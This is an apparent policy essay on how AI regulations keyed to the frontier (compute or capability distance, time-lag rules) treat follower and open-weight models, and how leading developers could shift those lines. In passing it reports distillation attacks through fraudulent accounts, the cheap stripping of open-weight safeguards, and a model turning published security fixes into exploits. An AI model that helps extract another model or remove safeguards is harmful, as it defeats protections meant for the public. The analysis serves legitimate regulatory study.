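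The leaders have also raised their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and then to spread. That is a good reason to begin with rules for the leaders.

They allow for two exceptions. Some tasks have a ceiling beyond which better performance is impossible or useless, so followers catch up completely. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have improved them little since. Some specialised models also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

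Falling costs alone don't explain why today's followers are so close to the frontier. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By the arithmetic above, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be nearly two years behind. That arithmetic uses rates for image recognition, which may be too slow for language models. But the best Chinese models are mostly four to eight months behind, so their developers must have other help.

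### Copying ideas, weights and outputs

Some of that help comes from ideas. A follower can read what leaders publish, hire their staff, or work out a method from the little that is public. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), several other developers had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. Just knowing that a method works helps a follower, which can then put its effort into that method instead of spreading it over many.

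Copying the leaders' ideas saves followers only some of the time and work. A follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do their own research. The leaders also copy the followers, especially those that publish their work. The leaders themselves now publish less. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

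A follower saves more when a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone can then download the model and build on it without paying for the original training. Pilz and colleagues describe this as immediate and irreversible diffusion, and they add that a competitor or a government might steal weights that a developer keeps private. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning note that European duties could extend to companies that modify a covered model, in which case their forecast of the number of models in scope would be too low.

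Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, needs only the access that a leader sells to its customers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the dispute is over rivals who do it without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting the abilities of its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In November, the chairs of two congressional committees wrote in a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers harvesting the outputs of American models through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks.

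Those figures measure how much the developers took, but it is harder to tell how much it helped them. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) from Claude. That would have been ample, since about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. Epoch AI tentatively concludes, from patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It also expects followers to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to get reasoning that works across many kinds of task. The committee chairs go further, saying that much of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities. Anthropic's numbers are consistent with that but don't establish it, since the same developers have also produced original methods that others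 now use.

A copy retains some of the original model's abilities better than others. The table gives the scores Epoch AI reports for R1 and for smaller models distilled from it. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
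| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion model lost less than five points on the mathematics and more than 22 on the science. If a dangerous skill survives distillation as well as the mathematics did, a copy could keep most of that skill while its average score fell well below the threshold. New York's legislators at one stage included a clause on distilled models in the RAISE Act but dropped it.

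### How far behind the followers are

Evaluators estimate a follower's lag by finding when the leaders first reached the same level. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. Using the same index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

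Two government bodies run their own tests. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026, using tests of cyber skills, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on short tasks GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched those released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

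The most recent estimate, published in October 2026, is also for cyber skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with the closed models.

| Follower | Test | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months (6 on the stricter count) | Epoch AI |
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | General index | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
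| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Five fields | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro matched models about two months old. CAISI committed to its list of tests beforehand and included some that are not public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74 percent, close to the 81 percent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private programming test, V4 Pro solved 44 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 78 percent. Epoch AI also thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Under a rule with a six-month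 lag, V4 Pro would be in scope by DeepSeek's figures but exempt by CAISI's.

The gap also depends on the skill. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding tasks such as designing web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later the British and American AI institutes jointly tested K3 and found it well below the leaders at attacking computers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The hardest step in their exploit test is running arbitrary code on the target machine. The strongest models managed this for 20 of 41 vulnerabilities on average, and K3 for none.

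When leaders advance in jumps, a follower can be only a few months behind them in time but a generation behind in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, a level a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60. A rule based on time lag might therefore include a model that a rule based on the gap in ability leaves out.

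All these estimates compare released models. Leading developers sometimes hold back their best models, so the lag behind those is probably longer. The estimates also describe the quickest followers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, and most of them must be further behind than the ones in the table.

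### Time in scope and the follower's lag

Under a distance rule with a factor of k, a level that the leader has just reached stays in scope for

T = log(k) / log(g) years

where g is the leader's yearly growth on whatever measure the rule uses. A follower that reaches the same level after a lag of ℓ is in scope on release if ℓ is less than T, and it then has T − ℓ left. If ℓ is more than T, the rule never covers it.

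With training compute growing four to five times a year, a factor-of-ten rule gives a T of 17 to 20 months. A follower that is eight months behind but uses as much compute as the leader did would be in scope on release and for another nine to 12 months.

If ability grows faster than compute, a similar rule based on ability is much weaker. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A rule that covered every model with at least a quarter of the leader's time horizon would therefore stop covering a given level two doublings, or about 7.2 months, after the leader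 reached it.

That is almost exactly the lag of the best followers. If the lags in the table carried over to METR's tasks, a follower four months behind would be in scope for 3.2 months, one seven months behind would be in scope for less than a week, and one eight months behind would be exempt on release. The exempt models would also be capable. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, so the line would be at six hours and 45 minutes. A model that succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled engineer six hours would have no duties.

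A regulator can use the same formula to choose the factor. At METR's pace, the factor must be about ten to keep a level in scope for 12 months, and about 15 to catch a follower 14 months behind, the widest lag Epoch AI recorded. If AI research then speeds up and the doubling time falls to 1.8 months, a factor of ten keeps a level in scope for only six months. A factor of four does so for only 3.6 months, which is shorter than any lag in the table.

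A time-lag rule needs no such calculation. Under the 12-month definitions of the Frontier Model Forum and Brundage and colleagues, nearly every leading follower would meet the capability test on release, with about four to eight months left in the window. So the fastest copies do not automatically escape a relative trigger, but they can if its drafters choose a short lag or a small factor, or measure the wrong thing.

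### How copies slip under a compute rule

The 17 to 20 months assume that a follower needs as much compute as the leader used. Copying exists largely to avoid that. If the follower reaches the leader's old level with e times less compute, it starts further below the leader, and the condition for being in scope on release becomes

ℓ < log(k/e) / log(g)

For a factor-of-ten rule, the longest lag that still leaves a follower in scope is:

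| Compute saved (e) | Leader's compute grows 4 times a year | Leader's compute grows 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 20 months | 17 months |
| 2 times | 14 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 10 months | 9 months |
| 5 times | 6 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 0 | 0 |

A fivefold saving is enough to exempt a follower seven months behind, and a tenfold saving exempts even one that matches the leader's model on the same day.

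Savings of that size seem to be common. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 of January 2026 used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 148 on the general index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 and used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 11 times as much. xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in the data, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP and scored 147. A rule set at a tenth of the largest run would have put the line at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost nine times the compute of K2.5. DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 used even less compute than K2.5. All three also fall below the European line of 10^25 FLOP, so a fixed compute threshold has the same weakness.

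The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, which exaggerates the contrast. Copying also accounts for only part of the saving. The rest comes from the followers' own engineering and from methods that everyone now shares. But the estimate for GPT-5 would have to be wrong by a factor of several to change the conclusion that a distance rule based on compute would cover the leading open models for almost no time.

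Better copying shortens a follower's lag behind the frontier, which brings the follower into scope under a rule based on ability. It also reduces the compute the follower needs, which takes it out of scope under a rule based on compute. A legislature worried about copies therefore has a strong reason to measure what models can do, even though compute is easier to check.

### When progress slows

Someone writing the rules can make a distance rule and a time-lag rule equivalent as long as the leader keeps a steady pace, but they are no longer equivalent if the pace changes.

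Suppose the leading model's time horizon is 32 hours. One rule covers models whose time horizons are within a factor of four of that, and the other covers models no more than 12 months behind the leader.

| Leader's doubling time | Line under the distance rule | Time in scope under the distance rule | Line under the time-lag rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 hours | 6 months | 2 hours |
| 6 months | 8 hours | 12 months | 8 hours |
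| 12 months | 8 hours | 24 months | 16 hours |
| 24 months | 8 hours | 48 months | 23 hours |

The two rules cover the same models when the doubling time is six months. If progress is faster, the time-lag rule also covers followers that a distance rule would release. If progress is slower, it covers fewer models than the distance rule. With a doubling time of two years, for example, it would exempt a model with a horizon of 20 hours, more than half the leader's.

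Followers keep improving during a slowdown. Suppose a follower has a horizon of six hours when the line under both rules is at eight, and its horizon keeps doubling every six months, as the leader's has until now. The leader then slows to one doubling a year. Under the distance rule, the line slows at once, and the follower comes into scope and takes on duties after about five months, with a horizon of about 11 hours. Under the time-lag rule, the line for the next 12 months depends on the leader's progress over the previous year, so it keeps rising at the old pace and the follower stays exempt. The follower comes into scope only after about 17 months, with a horizon of about 43 hours.

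A distance rule therefore copes better with a slowdown, and a time-lag rule with an acceleration. Acceleration is the more pressing case for now, because METR's doubling time is short and leaders increasingly use their own models for research. Epoch AI suggests this could widen the gap between leaders and followers over the next few years. If it does, followers' lags will grow, the time in scope under a distance rule will shrink, and more followers will be exempt on release.

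### Whether the world has adapted by the time copies arrive

The argument for a relative trigger is that society will have adapted to an ability by the time followers have it. Software companies would have fixed the flaws that the leader's model could find, and hospitals and banks would have prepared. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their strongest models to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. UK AISI likewise treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare.

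But this has to happen fast enough. Let A be the time society needs to prepare for an ability, counted from the day the leader first has it. If A is later than both T and ℓ, there is a gap, which starts at T or ℓ, whichever is later, and ends at A. During the gap, a new follower can release a model with that ability, free of the duties, before society is ready. Under the factor-of-four rule, T is 7.2 months. Suppose followers are six months behind. If preparation takes six months, there is no gap. If it takes two years, the gap is almost 17 months, and each of the dozens of slower followers can release its version in that time without testing it.

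Preparing for cyberattacks could take either amount of time, depending on the target. A browser maker can fix a flaw in days, but a hospital may run the same old equipment for years. Publishing a fix can even help attackers for a while. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment that used GLM-5.3 to analyse security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with a model half a year behind the frontier could therefore attack users before a fix reaches them.

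Preparation time in cyber security has also been short. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that its figure of four to seven months did not show whether open models would soon repeat the large advance that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. By September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had found Zhipu's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Five months earlier Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The committee chairs conclude that a six-month lead in cyber security is no longer a safe assumption. A shorter lag on one skill doesn't contradict Barry's figure of six to seven months, which is for cyber skills as a whole, but one skill may be enough for an attacker.

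An older model can also do damage. The committee chairs cite public reports that in late September and early October an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days, using an open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. No DeepSeek model has ranked at the frontier on a general test. The attack suggests that these banks, which have more money for security than most organisations, were not ready for models that a relative trigger might already have released. But a skilled attacker might have succeeded without AI, and one attack can't show how well banks in general have adapted.

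Biological attacks are harder still to defend against. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. If attackers have a lasting advantage, A may be many years, and no plausible lag or factor would cover it.

Followers may also have weaker safeguards than the leader had at the same level of ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with, though it resisted some kinds of manipulation better than other Chinese open models did. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive cyber work they gave it. When they compared it with the leading models, they switched off safeguards that the public versions of the leading models have. So a follower as capable as last year's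 leader may be riskier than that leader was, but the adaptation argument tends to assume the opposite.

If the follower's weights are open, even good safeguards do not last. The House committee chairs say that a user can strip them from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. Users can rename copies and build them into other products, where they are hard to trace, and the developer can't withdraw any of them. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, a regulator can bring it back under supervision by changing the rule, because its developer still controls it. With an open model, testing before release may be the only duty that does much good, and a developer that is exempt at release never has to do it. A regulator may also be unable to reach the foreign companies that release most of these models.

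Open models help defenders as well. Defenders can run them on private systems at little cost, and outside researchers can study them closely. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replies that this is overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument is strongest where one repair protects everyone, as with widely used software that updates itself, but Papadatos is more convincing about organisations that have to make each repair themselves.

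The adaptation argument therefore works for some abilities and developers. It is reasonable for a closed follower whose main danger is finding flaws in software that gets updated quickly, but weak for an open model that knows a great deal about pathogens. A general relative trigger applies the same lag or factor to both, so the rules can stop covering a model's knowledge of biology on the same day they stop covering its skill at finding software flaws.

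## How leaders can move the line that applies to others

Only the leader can move the line, because training or releasing a larger model changes which other models the rule covers. If the rule also bases its duties on the best practice in the industry, the leader's own safeguards change what every covered developer has to do. The leader would usually like its own lesser models to be exempt and its close rivals to stay covered. It gains from strict duties only if they cost its rivals much more than they cost the leader itself.

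### Scaling up to exempt a smaller model

Suppose a distance rule covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. The leader's largest model used 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which puts the line at 5 × 10^26. The rule also covers a cheaper model that the leader sells, trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and a rival's best model, trained with 10^27. The leader then trains a model with 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The line rises to 2 × 10^27, and both the cheaper model and the rival's model drop out of scope, although neither has changed.

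That result is mixed for the leader, because it frees a competitor along with its own product. A smaller increase would suit it better.

| Leader's largest run | Line | Leader's cheaper model (6 × 10^26) | Rival's model (10^27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered |
| 8 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^26 | Exempt | Covered |
| 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^27 | Exempt | Exempt |

Any training run between 6 × 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP exempts the leader's lower-compute model and leaves the rival in scope. The leader needs just over 20 percent more compute to reach that range.

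The leader saves money this way only if the extra compute costs less than the duties it avoids. Suppose the 5 × 10^27 run costs $1 billion, larger runs cost proportionally more, and the duties on the cheaper model cost $90 million. Avoiding those duties would pay for another 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A leader already planning a run of 5.6 × 10^27 would gain by stretching it to just over 6 × 10^27, but a leader planning to stay at 5 × 10^27 would not. The rule is therefore unlikely to prompt a new generation of models and more likely to affect the size of a run the leader had already planned. The extra compute also improves the model, so the net cost of stretching a run is lower than these figures suggest.

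Two features of the rule could reduce the reward. Some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to the whole company, so the leader keeps them as long as its largest model is in scope. And if the rule applies its test only at release, the existing cheaper model keeps its duties, and the leader would have to release a new version of the same size to benefit.

A rule based on compute also lets a developer move the line for everyone without having the most capable model, as xAI would have done with Grok 4 under a factor-of-ten rule.

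The method of counting compute can move the line, just as training can. Heim and Koessler found no standard method for measuring a model's compute. They recommend counting only pre-training, because later fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. A recital in the EU's AI Act instead suggests counting the compute for everything a developer does to improve a model before release. The difference mattered little in 2024, but developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. Suppose the leader's 5 × 10^27 FLOP of pre-training came with another 3 × 10^27 of reinforcement learning, and its cheaper model had almost none. If the regulator counts only pre-training, the line is at 5 × 10^26 and the cheaper model is covered. If it counts both, the line is at 8 × 10^26 and the cheaper model is exempt. The leader could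 therefore gain an exemption for its cheaper model by persuading the regulator to count both.

### Holding back a model to keep rivals in scope

If only released models count, a leader that wants its rivals covered can withhold its best model. In the example, the line stays at 5 × 10^26 FLOP while the 2 × 10^28 FLOP model is unreleased, so the rival remains covered. The leader can meanwhile use the new model for its own research.

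Under a 12-month time-lag rule like the Frontier Model Forum's, the effect comes later. If the leader finishes a model in January but releases it in July, the line rises the following July instead of the following January, so followers at that level stay in scope for six more months.

Withholding a model would be an expensive way to burden a competitor. If the new model would bring in $100 million a month, a six-month delay costs the leader $600 million in sales, far more than it could gain from a rival having to spend $90 million on compliance. Leaders have better reasons to withhold models, including a shortage of chips to run them and concerns about safety, as with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Whatever the motive, withholding a model keeps the line low under a rule that counts only widely deployed models. A limited release would cost the leader less, because a developer that sells its best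 model to a few hundred selected customers earns part of the revenue and can still argue that the model is not widely deployed.

A regulator could count unreleased models, but it would have to know about them. Counting them would also restore leaders' incentive to scale up, since a model trained only for internal use would raise the line as much as one on sale.

### Raising rivals' costs

Under some rules, what developers must do depends on the state of the industry. Article 55 of the AI Act, for example, requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". A leader that develops a better test or safeguard can therefore change what the rule requires of others.

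*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a large company might prefer raising its competitors' costs to predatory pricing, in which it sells at a loss until they give up. Raising their costs pays even if no competitor leaves the market, doesn't require a period of losses, and may be hard to reverse, which makes the threat credible. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which can exclude competitors at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

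Their model has one dominant company and many small ones. The small companies produce until their marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the market price. A measure that raises this cost makes them produce less, so the price rises. The dominant company certainly gains if

Δp > ΔAC

where Δp is the rise in price if it keeps its own output constant, and ΔAC is the rise in its own average cost. Suppose a duty to screen every request adds 10 cents to small developers' cost of processing a million tokens and 1 cent to the leader's, because the leader has already built an efficient screening system. If the price rises by 6 cents, the leader earns 5 cents more on every million tokens.

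The price rises less when customers are more willing to cut their purchases or switch sellers. If any increase would drive them all away, the leader gains nothing. Under a relative trigger, followers far enough behind the leader are exempt and can sell a substitute without the added cost. A leader that wants to profit from strict duties therefore needs the rule to cover its competitors too, but scaling up can leave them far enough behind to be exempt.

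Most duties in current AI law also don't raise marginal cost. Testing a model or writing a risk report costs the same however much the developer sells. A fixed cost like this doesn't change the price directly, but it can drive small companies out of the market or stop them from entering, which Salop and Scheffman treat as a separate effect.

### Hiding what is possible

Tying duties to current practice can also make a leader conceal its progress. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses the same incentive in planned economies, where officials used an enterprise's current output to set its next target. A manager who did well one year earned a reward but faced a harder target the next, so the best response was often to produce less than the enterprise could. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

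For an AI developer the choice might look like this. Let b be the one-off gain from showing customers a better safeguard, c the yearly cost of being legally bound to it, and r the yearly gain from forcing competitors to adopt it. If the standard lasts n years, the developer shows the safeguard when

b + rn > cn

Suppose a new filter for dangerous biology questions would win $30 million of business. Being bound to it for four years would cost $10 million a year, because the filter slows the model down and turns away some legitimate researchers. If r is zero, the developer gains $30 million and loses $40 million, so it does better by keeping the filter secret. If r is $5 million a year because the standard also brings in business at competitors' expense, the total gain is $50 million and the developer does better by publishing. The cost c is easy to overestimate, though, because a developer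 that intends to use the filter anyway loses only the freedom to drop it later.

*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models both incentives. A regulator announces a standard, companies invest in meeting it, the regulator revises the standard based on what they achieved, and the companies then compete. With a single company, only the ratchet effect operates, and the regulator's freedom to revise the standard makes society worse off. With several competitors, each has a reason to get ahead so that the regulator tightens the standard against the others. This can partly offset the ratchet effect, and a regulator that is free to revise the standard can sometimes get more clean technology than one that committed in advance.

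Puller gives cases of each. The appliance maker Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter rules. DuPont, a leader in substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals, planned to stop making those chemicals ahead of schedule, which some analysts saw as an attempt to speed up regulation. Chrysler favoured a stricter fuel standard in the 1980s after it had given up most of its large cars, while General Motors and Ford opposed it. By contrast, American car makers in the 1970s insisted they could not meet new emissions limits. Two months after the government extended the deadline, one of them announced technology that would meet them.

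Puller also notes that a regulator may refuse to tighten a standard if only one company can meet it, which limits the aggressive strategy. In 1998, the US Department of Energy worried that adopting the best company's level of efficiency for refrigerators might harm competition.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Since the late 1990s, Japan's Top Runner programme has based efficiency standards on the most efficient product on the market. Officials start from that product's performance, allow for expected technical progress, and set a target for a later year. Each manufacturer must meet the target on average across the units it ships in a category, so it can still sell some less efficient models. The programme covered 11 types of product at first and 31 by 2013. Japan's earlier efficiency standards, introduced in 1980, achieved little because officials seldom revised them and mostly negotiated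 them with industry, according to *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program*. The official guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), says that starting from an existing product makes targets clearer and quicker to set.

The guide also says that every category improved more than officials had expected, but its own figures show at least one exception. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) reproduces those figures with product names.

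| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger vehicles | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Electric rice cookers | 2003–2008 | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Wall-mounted air conditioners up to 4 kW | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

Products clearly became more efficient, but the comparison doesn't show how much of this the programme caused. Improvements would also have far exceeded expectations if manufacturers had kept better products off the market until officials had set the target.

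Amano and Ohashi (2018), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, tested this for televisions. Officials settled the standard around February 2009 and enforced it from April 2012. They used sales data for 854 models from April 2008 to March 2012, and focused on six manufacturers that sold 97 percent of the sets. The efficiency of the best new full-HD models jumped just after officials settled the standard, but there was no such jump among other sets.

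A jump can have other causes, so Amano and Ohashi estimated what buyers would pay for efficiency and what it cost each manufacturer. They then simulated tightening the standard from 100 to 110 percent of the best earlier product. To separate the two incentives, they applied the tighter standard first to everyone, then to each manufacturer alone, and then only to that manufacturer's competitors. The table shows the average change in yearly profit for the companies that had sold the most efficient sets.

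| Who must meet the tighter standard | Full-HD sets | Other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −$6.42 million | −$19.06 million |
| The manufacturer itself | −$6.37 million | −$18.84 million |
| Only its competitors | −$0.015 million | −$0.195 million |

In the last row, the most efficient manufacturers lost slightly even though the standard applied only to their competitors. Their profit margins rose because some inefficient sets disappeared, but they lost customers to competitors that now had to sell efficient sets and did so fairly cheaply. To make up for being bound by the standard themselves, they would have needed to gain 21.5 percent in market share in the second group and 154 percent in the first.

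An AI company that sells itself as the safest has the same problem. If the law makes its competitors adopt its safeguards, customers have one less reason to choose it. Amano and Ohashi expect companies to push for tighter standards only when their costs differ a great deal, and they think companies in most concentrated industries have similar costs. The largest AI developers probably have similar costs to one another, but a leader and a small follower do not.

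Competition can weaken the ratchet effect in other settings. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran experiments in which employers could respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. Workers held back when the labour market had no competition, but almost stopped doing so when it did. Television makers plausibly differ because one national standard binds them all, while a worker in a competitive market doesn't depend on a single employer. AI developers are closer to the television makers, although they can choose to some extent where they release a model.

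AI developers can probably hide improvements more easily than television makers could. A television's electricity use is on its label, and a manufacturer can hide a more efficient design only by not selling it. An AI developer can use a better safeguard internally, or only for some customers, without anyone outside knowing how well it works.

### The Clean Air Act's best 12 percent

For existing plants, American law on toxic air pollution uses an average of the leaders instead of the single best. Section 112(d)(3) of the Clean Air Act requires standards for these plants to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of plants in the category, or by the best five if the category has fewer than 30 plants. New plants must match the best-controlled similar plant. The Environmental Protection Agency has to review each standard every eight years and has issued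 rules for more than 174 categories of industry.

Averaging makes it harder for one company to move the standard. Suppose the five cleanest plants emit 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product, for an average of 6. If the cleanest plant halves its emissions, the average falls only to 5.8. A limit based on the cleanest plant alone would fall from 2 to 1. Averaging therefore gives that plant's owner less power to burden the others and less reason to hide an improvement.

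For categories with 30 or more plants, the statute goes further by leaving out any plant that only recently reached the "lowest achievable emission rate", a strict limit defined elsewhere in the Act. The cut-off is 18 months before the EPA proposes the standard or 30 months before it issues the final version, whichever is later. A plant that installs the best available equipment just before the EPA sets the standard therefore doesn't tighten the rule for anyone. Lawmakers writing AI duties could use a similar delay, counting a new safeguard towards the standard only after a year or two in use. But they would give up the speed that makes a moving standard attractive.

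The evidence on whether the EPA's air toxics standards reduced emissions is mixed. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements in Air Toxics Emissions Data Needed to Conduct Residual Risk Assessments* (2007) concluded that emissions had fallen partly because of the standards, but raised doubts about the reliability of the data. Fraas and Egorenkov (2018), in *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, studied five of the most expensive rules from 1995 to 2000, looking at how plants' emissions changed between each rule's publication and its compliance date. Printing plants and paper mills made important reductions, although the mills fell short of the EPA's forecast. The working-paper version, *A Retrospective Study of EPA's Air Toxics Program*, reports little or no additional reduction in oil refining, pharmaceuticals and wood furniture.

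Neither evaluation checked whether plants had held back before the EPA measured them, so the American evidence can't show whether averaging prevents the ratchet effect. It does suggest that a standard based on the best performers can be expensive without changing much. An AI version would also work differently because the industry is so small. With only seven or eight developers near the frontier, the best five would be most of them, and the standard would be close to ordinary practice.

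### Influence over official updates

Where the line moves only when officials change it, as under Article 51(3) of the AI Act or after California's annual review, a leader has to persuade them. If nobody acts, the line stays the same, and as more models pass 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, it covers more of the leader's competitors and more of its own cheaper models. A leader that wants its competitors covered can therefore wait, but one that wants its cheaper models exempt needs officials to change the line, which in California takes a new law. The European procedure is quicker but gives more weight to technical evidence.

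Much of that evidence comes from the companies. A leading developer knows more than anyone about how risky its models are and how much its training methods have improved, two of Heim and Koessler's reasons for moving a threshold. It could stress reassuring test results if it wanted the threshold raised, or efficiency gains if it wanted it lowered, and everything it told officials could be true. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) examines this tactic in American health and safety standards. It describes conditions under which companies seek stricter standards for their own products, and how they get them by choosing which scientific information to provide.

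A public body that runs its own tests, as CAISI does, depends less on what companies choose to disclose. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants CAISI to write the moving federal definition. But Maldonado also wants CAISI to consult the private sector, and the companies with the most to contribute would be those whose models define the frontier.

### What developers asked for, and the charge of capture

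The main public proposals from a leading developer in 2025 focused on company size rather than distance from the frontier. In July, Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law for the largest developers, with example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital, to be reviewed periodically. In September it endorsed SB 53 and called 10^26 FLOP an acceptable starting point, but warned that this threshold might miss some powerful models.

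A month later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that Anthropic had supported this exemption to protect startups.

In 2026, Maldonado objected to the compute threshold itself. Citing an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, Maldonado argued that a line meant for a handful of systems would soon impose compliance costs on many harmless ones. A definition that tracks the frontier would ease the burden on developers behind it, but also on the leaders' own cheaper models.

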